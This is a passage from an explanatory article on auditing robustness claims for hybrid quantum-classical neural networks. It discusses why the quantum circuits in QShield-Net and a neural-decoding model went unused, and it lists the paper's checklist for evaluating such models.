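The classical additions also went unused, so the cause is probably not specific to quantum circuits. ResNet-18 could already do the task, and the training method pulls parameters toward zero unless they help. *Quantum-Inspired Hybrid Neural Networks for Neural Decoding* (2026) describes a similar outcome in a model that recognizes imagined handwriting from brain recordings. Training with exact gradients from the parameter-shift rule reduced the weight of the model's four-qubit circuit to about 0.003. The experiment measured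 accuracy but did not measure robustness.

Two designs are too few to show that quantum circuits never help hybrid models. *The Role of Quantum in Hybrid Quantum-Classical Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that any benefit depends heavily on the design and the data. Azimi and colleagues suggest testing models in which the circuit must contribute to the decision, for example by fixing the strength of its contribution.

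### Checks for other hybrid models

The paper ends with a checklist of twelve items. Some repeat standard advice about strong attacks and gradient masking. These are the most useful additions for hybrid models:

- **Analyze the circuit as the software implements it.** Evaluators should check whether a classical program could produce the same measurement statistics and whether the output depends on the input at all. In QShield-Net, this analysis ruled out quantum processing before any attack.
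- **Retrain classical controls.** They should include every non-quantum ingredient of the hybrid model, such as pixel noise. Switching components off in a finished model can locate a gain, but it can't show how each component influenced training.
- **Use several training runs.** The uncertainty should cover the variation between runs as well as the choice of test images.
- **Vary the noise that supposedly helps.** Evaluators should remove the noise and also strengthen it, using the same noise model.
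- **Report each class and several losses.** Overall robust accuracy hid the constant vote for class 0, and a single loss could have made the model look several times as robust.
- **Measure how much the circuit contributes.** Evaluators should also attack the model without the circuit. Otherwise they can't distinguish a circuit that doesn't help from one that the model ignores.

Azimi and colleagues simulated every circuit, and they list audits on real hardware with realistic noise as future work. To test whether device noise helps, such an audit would need a circuit whose output depends on the image and has a substantial effect on the label. It would also need to vary device noise separately from any pixel noise, because the gain that survived in QShield-Net came from the pixels.
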